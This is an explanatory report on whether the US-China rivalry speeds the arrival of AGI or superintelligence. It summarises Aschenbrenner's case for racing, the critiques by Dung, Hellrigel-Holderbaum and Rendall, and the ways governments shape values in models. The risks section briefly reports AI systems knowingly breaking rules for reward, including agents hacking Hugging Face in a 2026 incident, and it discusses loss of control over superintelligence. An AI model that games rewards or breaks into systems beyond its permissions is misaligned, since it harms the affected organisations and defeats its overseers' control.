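# The AI race between the United States and China, and whether it brings advanced AI sooner

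## The claim, its terms and a short history

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and since about 2017 many officials, executives and researchers have described the two countries as being in a race. Often they add that the race will bring very advanced AI sooner than it would otherwise arrive. This claim is about timing and does not settle whether racing is wise. Someone who accepts it could favour racing so that America gets there first, or dread the race because developers in a hurry may build something that nobody can control.

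President Trump summed up the motive for the race in September 2026 when he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He was playing down calls for tighter checks on AI. A day earlier Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had asked the industry to slow down. But Amodei also thinks that China limits how far America can slow. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his argument that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Although the two men disagree about restraining AI, both treat China as a reason not to restrain it too much.

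### The chain

Spelled out, the claim has four steps:

1. Leaders in one country believe that whoever first builds advanced AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. They therefore spend more on AI than they otherwise would, regulate it less and tolerate more risk from it.
3. Leaders in the rival country respond in kind.
4. Advanced AI arrives sooner.

Someone can think that a lasting advantage is imaginary and still think that the race brings AI forward, because leaders only have to believe in the advantage and act on it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a long article against the race story, quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race towards lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". The article adds that such a fiction could be self-fulfilling.

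Whether leaders act *because* of the belief matters much more. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* lists years of examples, including technology executives who warned that privacy rules or antitrust cases would hand the lead to Chinese companies. Suppose an official wanted lighter rules anyway and mentioned China to win the vote. If the mention of China won the vote, the rivalry changed the policy, even though the official had another motive. If the vote would have gone the same way without it, the rivalry affected only what the official said. We can't tell these cases apart from public statements about the race alone.

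The chain does not require the rival to respond. If American developers are ahead, an American government that hurries them along brings the date forward even if China does nothing. A response keeps the race going, because each side's effort gives the other a reason for the next round.

On the last step, extra effort brings advanced AI sooner only if it eases whatever is limiting progress. More public money does little where private investors would have paid anyway, and repealing a rule saves no time if it wasn't delaying anyone.

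### The terms

"Advanced AI" covers at least two levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. People disagree about how capable it must be, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used. Transformer points out that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests broad use across society, with less of the sense of a threshold that the English term has acquired. A Chinese official who endorses "general-purpose artificial intelligence" may therefore not be endorsing what an American engineer means by AGI.

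Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. But the Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "superintelligence", or SI, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) explains in its account of a speech by the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. An American official who speaks of the SI race may therefore mean a race to build machines far more intelligent than people, or competition over AI more broadly, including chatbots and chip sales.

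A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such models with compute, the computing work available for training and running AI, measured in operations or chips. Buying compute is the most direct way to turn money into capability. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. It takes time and staff, and a developer who fears a rival may skimp on it, which is one example of what "tolerate more risk" means.

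A timeline is the expected date, or the spread of dates, at which AI will reach a stated level. The claim that the race brings advanced AI "sooner" is a claim about timelines. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AGI will exist by 2035, but would have said 2037 without the rivalry, she believes the rivalry brings AGI two years sooner. She could also express this as a higher chance of AGI before a fixed date, such as 2030, which may be more useful to anyone who wants to know how much time remains for alignment work.

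### Finish lines, arms races and diffusion

People use the word "race" for three rather different contests, and they differ in what they do to dates.

A race in the strict sense has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins. For AI, the line would be AGI or superintelligence, and the prize would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. Transformer identifies three ideas that spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would seize lasting dominance. The race has a finish line only if all three are true. If AGI is decades away, there is little reason to rush now. If it arrives gradually, a country a few months behind will have a system nearly as good. If dominance doesn't last, the loser can catch up afterwards.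 But if all three are true, a month's delay could leave a country under its rival's lasting dominance. Leaders then have reason to accept almost any expense or danger to avoid delay, and a stronger motive to bring AGI sooner than in any other version of the contest.

An arms race has no finish line. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships for well over a decade before 1914, and no single ship could have decided the contest, because what mattered was relative strength at any given moment. States in an arms race may spend enormous sums, which may well speed up the technology, but they have no special reason to reach a particular threshold a few weeks before their rivals.

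The third contest is over diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and into export markets. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion that AGI is close a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong" (both quoted in Transformer). A country could win this contest with models a year behind the best if they were cheap and its factories used them well. Rivalry over diffusion directs effort towards sales, standards and adoption. The revenue may later pay for bigger models, but the effect on the date of AGI is indirect.

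American officials have never settled on one of these. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in its *Final Report* (2021), denied that the contest resembled the race to the Moon. In a chapter titled *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, it expected the nation with the most resilient and productive economic base to lead the world, a view closer to diffusion than to a sprint. Trump's remark in Ireland sounds like it describes a race with a finish line, while Sacks, in the same administration, was describing market share.

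Qian complains that people talking about the "AI race" mix the capability of frontier models with talent, electricity, data and adoption. Her example of electricity shows how this misleads. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people cite this as a sign that China will win. But more electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack, so the figure shows little about who will have the best model, and less about when they will have it.

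### Sooner than what?

Anyone who says the rivalry brings advanced AI sooner is comparing the actual world with an imagined one. That imagined world could be any of three, and people switch between them.

One is a world in which nobody in China builds advanced models. This removes the rival, but it also removes Chinese engineers' published methods and their open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify). Qian puts Chinese talent at 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and it is also unclear whether these people would have entered the field. If AGI came later in this world, one couldn't say how much of the delay was due to the missing rival and how much to the missing research.

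Another is a world with both efforts but no rivalry. Chinese and American companies still build models, and both governments still want growth and better public services, but neither government changes its spending, its rules or its tolerance for risk because of the other. This is plausible. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before their government set any targets. American companies also had customers to win long before the US government took an interest.

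The last is a world with no competition between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't compete for customers, capital and staff, and neither do their Chinese counterparts. AGI might come much later in such a world, but that would show the effect of commercial rivalry, which in reality would continue even if the two governments became friends. When an American executive says his company can't slow down because somebody else will get there first, he may mean another American company rather than a Chinese one.

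The claim that the race between the United States and China brings advanced AI sooner is about the difference between the actual world and one in which both countries develop AI without rivalry. Suppose, to use invented dates, that AGI arrives in 2032 as things stand, in 2033 with no state rivalry, in 2035 with no Chinese AI effort and in 2040 with no competition between companies. The rivalry then brings AGI one year sooner. It would be a mistake to credit the rivalry with three years, which is the effect of the Chinese effort, or with eight, which is the effect of competition between companies.

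Without the rivalry there would be no export controls, the American rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so the comparison has to count what the rivalry slows down as well as what it speeds up. Companies also sometimes use the state rivalry for commercial ends. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public funds to keep pace. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. If the government had provided the money out of fear of China, the funding would still have counted as part of the state rivalry, whatever Altman's motives, because the test is the government's reason for acting.

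### From 2017 to 2026

American fears of losing an AI race date largely from July 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). In the plan's opening lines, the State Council wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" for China, so Americans were not alone in seeing a benefit in being early. China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises the plan's targets, which were to draw level with the world's best by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030.

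Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, took the timetable seriously. According to the AI Now Institute, he said of China at a security conference that November, "By 2025 they will be better than us." He was wrong, at least about frontier models, as Qian reports that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report, published on 1 March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The commission's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* said America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". According to Transformer, the commissioners asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking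 equipment.

Sweeping controls followed in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and according to Transformer, key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI only after it was. Washington had therefore begun to treat AI as a contest with China before most officials saw AGI as the goal.

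On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that impressed Americans who had assumed the United States was comfortably ahead. On the same day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks later argued that R1 proved Trump right to revoke it. R1 may have justified the decision, but it is unlikely to have caused it, because Trump acted on the day of the model's release. The reasons officials give after a decision may not be what caused it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens with the statement that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Its proposals include removing regulatory barriers and approving AI infrastructure faster.

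In 2026 the two governments began to talk about AI while continuing to compete over it. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious AI incidents, though its scope was still unclear. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US government had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. On 4 December Trump told journalists that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026).

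## The case for reaching advanced AI before China

Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, but he doesn't explain what the winner gains or why coming second would be so bad. The fullest answer comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). It is the chapter on China in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays he published in June 2024. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he had a financial interest in the future he forecast.

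### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would exist by 2027. He expected superintelligence soon afterwards, once AI systems could do AI research. A country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists, each smarter than the best humans, and could put them to work on weapons. He thought they might make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade.

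Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive such a lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had military technology about 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He argues that nuclear weapons wouldn't save the loser, because the leader could track down submarines, sabotage launchers with tiny drones and shoot down anything the loser did fire.

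He expects China's government to mobilise once it realises how valuable AGI is, though he doesn't claim that China was racing in 2024. He thinks that once it mobilises, China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than America and by stealing American algorithms, or even a finished model. So he wants the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort before one begins.

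Aschenbrenner also gives a safety reason for wanting a long lead. He believes that developers could lose control of superintelligence. With a two-month lead, he argues, America would have to rush through the most dangerous stretch of development for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could pause for, say, six months to work on alignment. He has little faith in a treaty as an alternative, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months.

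Aschenbrenner's plan would not necessarily bring advanced AI sooner. A lead can grow because the leader speeds up or because the rival slows down, and only the first shortens timelines. Much of what he asks for in this chapter, such as tighter security at American laboratories, works by slowing China down. And if America used part of its lead to work on safety, superintelligence would arrive later than in a close race.

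### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, called much more plainly for speeding up. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the recommendation, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

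The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. Unlike Aschenbrenner, it did not recommend slowing down for safety once America is ahead. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI, so it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover".

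Dario Amodei's version is more cautious. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* tied hopes for a more democratic world to democracies reaching advanced AI before authoritarian states. The physicist Max Tegmark attacks this "entente" strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called China the country with "the greatest likelihood of surpassing" America in AI, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. He argued that democracies must therefore move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's summary, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. That May, his company, Anthropic, argued in *2028 AI leadership* that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. This is again more a case for holding China back than for speeding America up. The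 newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses the company of taking such beliefs on faith.

### Four assumptions

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out what someone has to believe for racing to make sense. They find four assumptions:

1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. Successfully controlling AGI, while competitors do not, gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage.
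3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI or is likely to.

Proponents often add that AGI should come sooner because it would cure diseases and make everyone richer. This argument would apply even if China didn't exist, so it isn't part of the case for racing China.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimated dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Amodei thought in January 2026 that powerful AI could be two years away. If he is right, what governments do this year matters a great deal, but if AGI arrives in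 2047, a one-year lead today is weak evidence of who will be ahead then.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it matters who gains a decisive strategic advantage. A hostile state with that much power would be a grave threat even if it had no plans to spread tyranny. But it also matters who holds that power within a country. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could put a dictator in power in America.

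The assumption that a rival is racing differs from the others because a country can make it true by racing itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there was no race to AGI when they wrote, because governments were putting relatively little money into the most capable systems, staff still moved between laboratories and countries, and many developers released open-weight models. Washington's conduct has been mixed. It has loosened export controls enough to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists looser controls among the ways events have departed from Aschenbrenner's forecast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the United States races anyway, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race too, which would make the assumption true. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain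 that its rival would race regardless, because they think no country is ever certain of that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may well be right that there was no race, but the rivalry could still affect when AGI arrives, because their definition of racing is strict. They count a country as racing only if the wish to reach AGI before others mainly drives its actions on frontier AI. A government that waives a safety rule partly out of fear of China and partly because companies asked it to isn't racing by that definition, but it may still bring AGI forward.

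### From a lead to dominance

The whole case depends most heavily on the decisive strategic advantage, since without it the contest has no finish line.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that very advanced AI could dominate a world that had only today's systems, but rivals will be improving their AI too. They imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level, AI can overpower everyone one level below. But it may be that AI at level 30 can overpower AI at level 15 and do very little to AI at level 29. In that case, the leader can dominate only by getting far ahead and staying there.

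Several things make that hard. Extra compute and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than pushing ahead. A follower can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, or steal from the leader. On a common five-level scale of security, AI companies are at about level two or three, while keeping out a determined and well-resourced state requires level five. And a state that sees its rival about to get much further ahead can sabotage the rival's data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them.

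Anthropic's own account of the competition partly supports the doubters. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the company cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity would be only four per cent of Nvidia's in 2026. Yet Anthropic accepts that Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, partly through smuggled chips and American compute in foreign data centres. This shows how much of a lead can be lost in these ways, but it doesn't prove that compute matters little, since Chinese developers evidently have more of it than Huawei makes.

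Even a large lead in AI would give a country a military advantage only if it could turn that into a lead in weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. If wars depend on huge numbers of drones, a country would still have to manufacture them, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

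Aschenbrenner replies that AI will speed up AI research, which could make even a short lead decisive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American company gets AI capable of doing AI research six months before its Chinese rival, and that its research then runs ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the American company has made five years' worth of ordinary progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this could happen if each gain in algorithms leads to another at least as large, but nobody knows whether it would.

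But Aschenbrenner's figures don't show that a lead of months would open a gap like the one in the Gulf War. A century of military progress in just under a decade is a little over ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a gap of 20 to 30 years takes roughly two to three years to open, and six months opens a gap of five or six years. When Aschenbrenner suggests that "mere months" could be decisive, he is relying instead on the idea that the first superintelligences could disable a rival's forces by hacking, or threaten all its leaders with small drones, before anyone had rebuilt an army around superintelligence. That is conceivable, but the Gulf War is not evidence for it, because the coalition won with weapons it had already built in large numbers.

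The assumption also requires the country to control its superintelligence. A country gains nothing from a superintelligence it can't control, and if AI improves itself at ten times the normal speed, its developers have far less time to notice that something is wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think an explosion in AI capabilities would make it less likely that any human ends up with the advantage. The leader is most likely to lose control under the same conditions that might make a lead of a few months decisive.

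### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what America would do if it reached AGI a year or two ahead of China and kept control of it. China would then know that AGI is possible, have some idea of how to build it and have every reason to hurry. America could hack Chinese laboratories on a massive scale, seek approval for air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or license its AGI to China in the hope of buying it off. It could also enjoy a year of very fast growth and watch China catch up. Gwern suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest, in which case winning would have achieved very little.

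He compares this with the original Manhattan Project. The scientists set out to beat Hitler to the bomb, but it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious project. America built the bomb anyway, which ensured that the Soviet Union would want one. America was not prepared to carry out any plan for keeping its monopoly.

Aschenbrenner argues that once it is clear America will win, it should offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on dangerous uses and on the spread of the technology. His model is America's offer of help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for promises not to build weapons.

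The precedent is weaker than he suggests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, nearly twenty years after the Soviet Union got the bomb. Its bargain restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, but it came too late to stop America's main rival from getting them.

Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how the deal would work. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable losses. Aschenbrenner partly concedes the danger in a footnote, where he describes a limited window before someone pulls irreversibly ahead, during which there is a big incentive to disable the enemy's computers. So China would have to believe both that it had lost and that it would be safe after losing. It is hard to see what America could promise that would convince a much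 weaker China it would be safe.

### A loop between beliefs

If AGI is two years away, racing looks urgent. People may also be tempted to infer the reverse, that a government racing to AGI must have reason to think AGI is close. Kuiken came near to this inference when he started from the premise that everyone was heading for AGI, although he was arguing about who should get there first, not when.

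A single forecast could be mistaken for several independent ones. For example, a researcher might publish a forecast of AGI by 2027, which leads an American commission to recommend a crash programme. Officials in Beijing might then assume that Washington knows something and start their own programme, which analysts in Washington might cite as a sign that AGI must be near. All four would then believe that AGI is near, but only because of the first forecast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do report that Aschenbrenner's essays have been influential in American policy circles, and Aschenbrenner himself predicts that China's leaders will take notice as a consensus forms that AGI is close.

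A race can be evidence that AGI is coming sooner, because the added money and talent may speed up the work, but it is not further evidence that the original forecast was right. If two governments double their spending on compute, a forecaster has reason to shorten her timeline, because that spending is a cause of progress. But if she shortens it because the governments seem convinced, she may be counting the same opinion twice. Shorter published timelines therefore can't, on their own, show that the rivalry has brought AGI closer.

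The assumptions behind racing are also linked. Someone who comes to expect AI to rapidly improve itself has a reason to think both that AGI is near and that a small lead could be decisive. They may feel that two independent arguments have convinced them, although both depend on the same expectation.

### The risks of racing

Both sides in this debate usually assume that racing brings AGI sooner, and disagree about whether that would be good. In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues say they think AGI coming sooner would be dangerous in three ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are two of the paper's three authors, so it develops their earlier argument more than it independently confirms it.

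One danger of racing is that America could lose, since at most one side can win. The authors don't think China is obviously trying to beat America to superintelligence. If American racing provokes China into trying, the United States will have given itself a serious opponent that it could lose to.

Another risk is war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker state might be tempted to automate the launch of its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two countries might each go to war expecting to win. A country might also attack first if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this last possibility, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking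 a nuclear power over its software would take extraordinary nerve. But they note that America risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China could fight over anyway.

The last danger, and in their view potentially the worst, is that nobody stays in control. A race would cut the time available for alignment research and draw staff away from it. They see signs that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

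Supporters of racing make a serious argument that slower progress in AI would also slow alignment research, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems and increasingly hope to use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could be true but still think racing makes AI less safe. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they get less safety work done with each one. Much of that work also consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

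Aschenbrenner wants America to have a long lead so that it can stop without falling behind. His plan also depends on the American government choosing to stop. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the administration would, since it has announced its pursuit of global dominance in AI and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

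## The demand that advanced AI carry Western values

Supporters of racing often argue that it matters who wins because advanced AI should be democratic, or American, or reflect the values of the free world. People use such phrases to make at least three different demands. One is that democratic countries should control the most powerful systems. Another is that the systems themselves should express liberal or American values in what they write and do. A third is that the world should run on American chips and models rather than Chinese ones.

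A country could meet one of these demands and fail the others. For example, an elected government could control a model that produces propaganda, a Chinese company could publish a model that gives liberal answers, and a dictator could buy American chips and use them to spy on dissidents. The demands also give different reasons to hurry, so it matters which one a speaker means.

### Control by democracies

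Sam Altman of OpenAI called for democratic control of AI in a Washington Post article in July 2024. Ma (2024) reports in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* that Altman described two possible futures and wrote, "There is no third option." In one, the United States and its allies build AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it. In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use AI to entrench and extend their power.

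Altman expected authoritarian regimes to use AI to keep themselves in power and to threaten others. He warned that if they took the lead, they could force companies in America and elsewhere to hand over user data and develop a new generation of cyberweapons. He proposed an American-led coalition with better security to protect its lead, far more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and shared norms for developing AI. In *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained to Axios that he wasn't seeing "the level of seriousness that this warrants". More data centres may well bring advanced AI sooner, and OpenAI would be among the companies that use them.

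Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he sees no strong reason to think AI naturally favours democracy. He thinks it will probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, so people who want it to support individual rights will have to fight for that. His best guess at a strategy is an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.

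The coalition would then have "robust military superiority" as its stick and a share in the benefits of AI as its carrot. It would offer that share to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off taking the bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. He adds that this would be very difficult to achieve.

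In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains why he finds the alternative so frightening. A dictator today needs people to carry out his orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. With powerful AI, he would need far fewer of them. Drones could follow every citizen, and an AI system reading everybody's messages could find disloyalty before it spread. Amodei thinks the people most likely to suffer are the Chinese, who have no say in what their government does.

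### Liberal or American answers

Democratic control of AI doesn't determine how a model answers questions about religion, race or history. The Trump administration addressed this in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The White House's official page, *America's AI Action Plan*, includes the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". Under it, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), officials called for AI systems built "from the ground up" with free expression in mind. They added that government policy should not interfere with this, and that the AI the government buys should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

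On the same day, Trump signed an order on government purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Under the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, agencies may buy only models built on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicates uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't slant answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Trump said at the time that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

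The order is narrower than the remark. It covers only what federal agencies buy, and its text admits that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), it also acknowledges technical limits and allows exceptions for national security systems. Officials may therefore exempt the systems that would matter most in a conflict with China. The one dogma Trump singled out is also American, so the order was not meant to keep Chinese Communist ideas out of AI.

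China's government makes a broader demand. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of these values includes democracy, freedom and the rule of law, so the words alone don't show how a Chinese model should differ from an American one. Their effect depends on who decides whether an answer violates them. In China the Communist Party decides, and voters can't replace it with a party that would decide differently.

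An American developer who dislikes the order can give up federal contracts and still sell to everyone else, while a Chinese developer who dislikes the rules would have to stop serving the Chinese public. But the American order may also affect other customers, because a company that doesn't want to train a separate model for the government may give everyone the one that meets the government's terms.

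### American technology abroad

The demand that the world run on American technology is about market share. In OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, urged the government to aim at "winning diffusion", which meant getting as much of the world as possible to build on what he called democratic infrastructure. He used sales terms to describe the goal, defining the total market as the entire world except China and its few allies, and the serviceable market as the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails". He said America should help as many of these countries as possible commit to doing so.

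Lehane would sort countries into three tiers. Those that commit to using AI in ways that give their citizens more freedom could join the top tier and buy American AI fairly freely. China and a small group of countries aligned with it would get none. The middle tier would contain only countries that had let restricted chips or other American technology leak to China and its allies. A country's record on elections would not affect whether it was put there, so an autocracy that prevented such leaks could apparently join the top tier just by making the commitment.

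Lehane also explained that, for OpenAI, "democratic AI" involves free and fair competition, and freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit if they follow sensible safety standards. It also means stopping governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. These principles concern how people sell and use AI, not what a model should answer. Taken literally, the ban on coercing other states would also rule out much of what Amodei proposes to do with the "stick" in his strategy.

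The administration shares the commercial aim. According to the law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, the Commerce and State Departments are to work with industry to offer allies "full-stack AI export packages" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards.

Spreading American technology can conflict directly with keeping advanced AI under the control of democracies. Transformer reports that David Sacks, while he advised the White House on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Amodei has likened selling China chips for this purpose to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Both men want America to win, but Amodei thinks the chip sales that Sacks counts as a victory would help China. The sales could also bring advanced AI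 sooner in China, which is not what most people who talk about Western values want.

### How values get into a model

A government can't simply order an AI model to hold certain values. Developers influence what a model writes at several stages, and only some of them are easy to control from outside:

1. **Training text.** The developer trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Views that are common in that text become more likely in the model's answers. If censors have removed one side of an argument from the text, the model will see little of it.
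2. **Human ratings.** People compare possible answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The raters usually follow written guidelines. Whoever writes these can decide, for example, whether a good answer about abortion has to give both sides.
3. **Written principles.** The developer sets out how the model should behave and uses that document in training, for instance by having a model criticise and rewrite answers that break it. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, which Amodei describes as mostly high-level principles and values, with a few absolute prohibitions.
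4. **System instructions.** The company running the model puts text in front of each conversation to tell it how to behave. The company can change this text in minutes without retraining anything.
5. **Output filters.** A separate program checks the model's answers and blocks some of them. Anthropic uses one to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. In some models, Amodei reports, such filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. A censor could use the same technique against criticism of the government.

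Governments can most easily prescribe filters and system instructions, because a company can add them to a finished model and an inspector can check them by asking the model forbidden questions. A government could also require a company to adopt certain written principles or give its raters certain guidelines, but it would be harder to check that these had the intended effect. It could ban particular books or websites from the training text, but it couldn't dictate what a model will infer from the billions of pages that remain, because even the developers don't know that in advance.

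Both governments have roughly taken the simpler course of prescribing the result and leaving the method to the company. When a Chinese company has to uphold core socialist values, its engineers must decide which texts to leave out of the training data, which answers to reward and which questions to block. They have good reason to be cautious, since the company will be in trouble if the model offends the authorities but probably won't be if the model refuses a harmless question. Similarly, an American company that wants a federal contract has to turn "ideological neutrality" into guidelines for raters.

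Such rules have less effect once a model leaves the country. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the original filters and system instructions. The model keeps whatever the developer trained into it, but the new owner can change that too with further training. So a Chinese model on a server in Brazil may reflect only some of Beijing's preferences.

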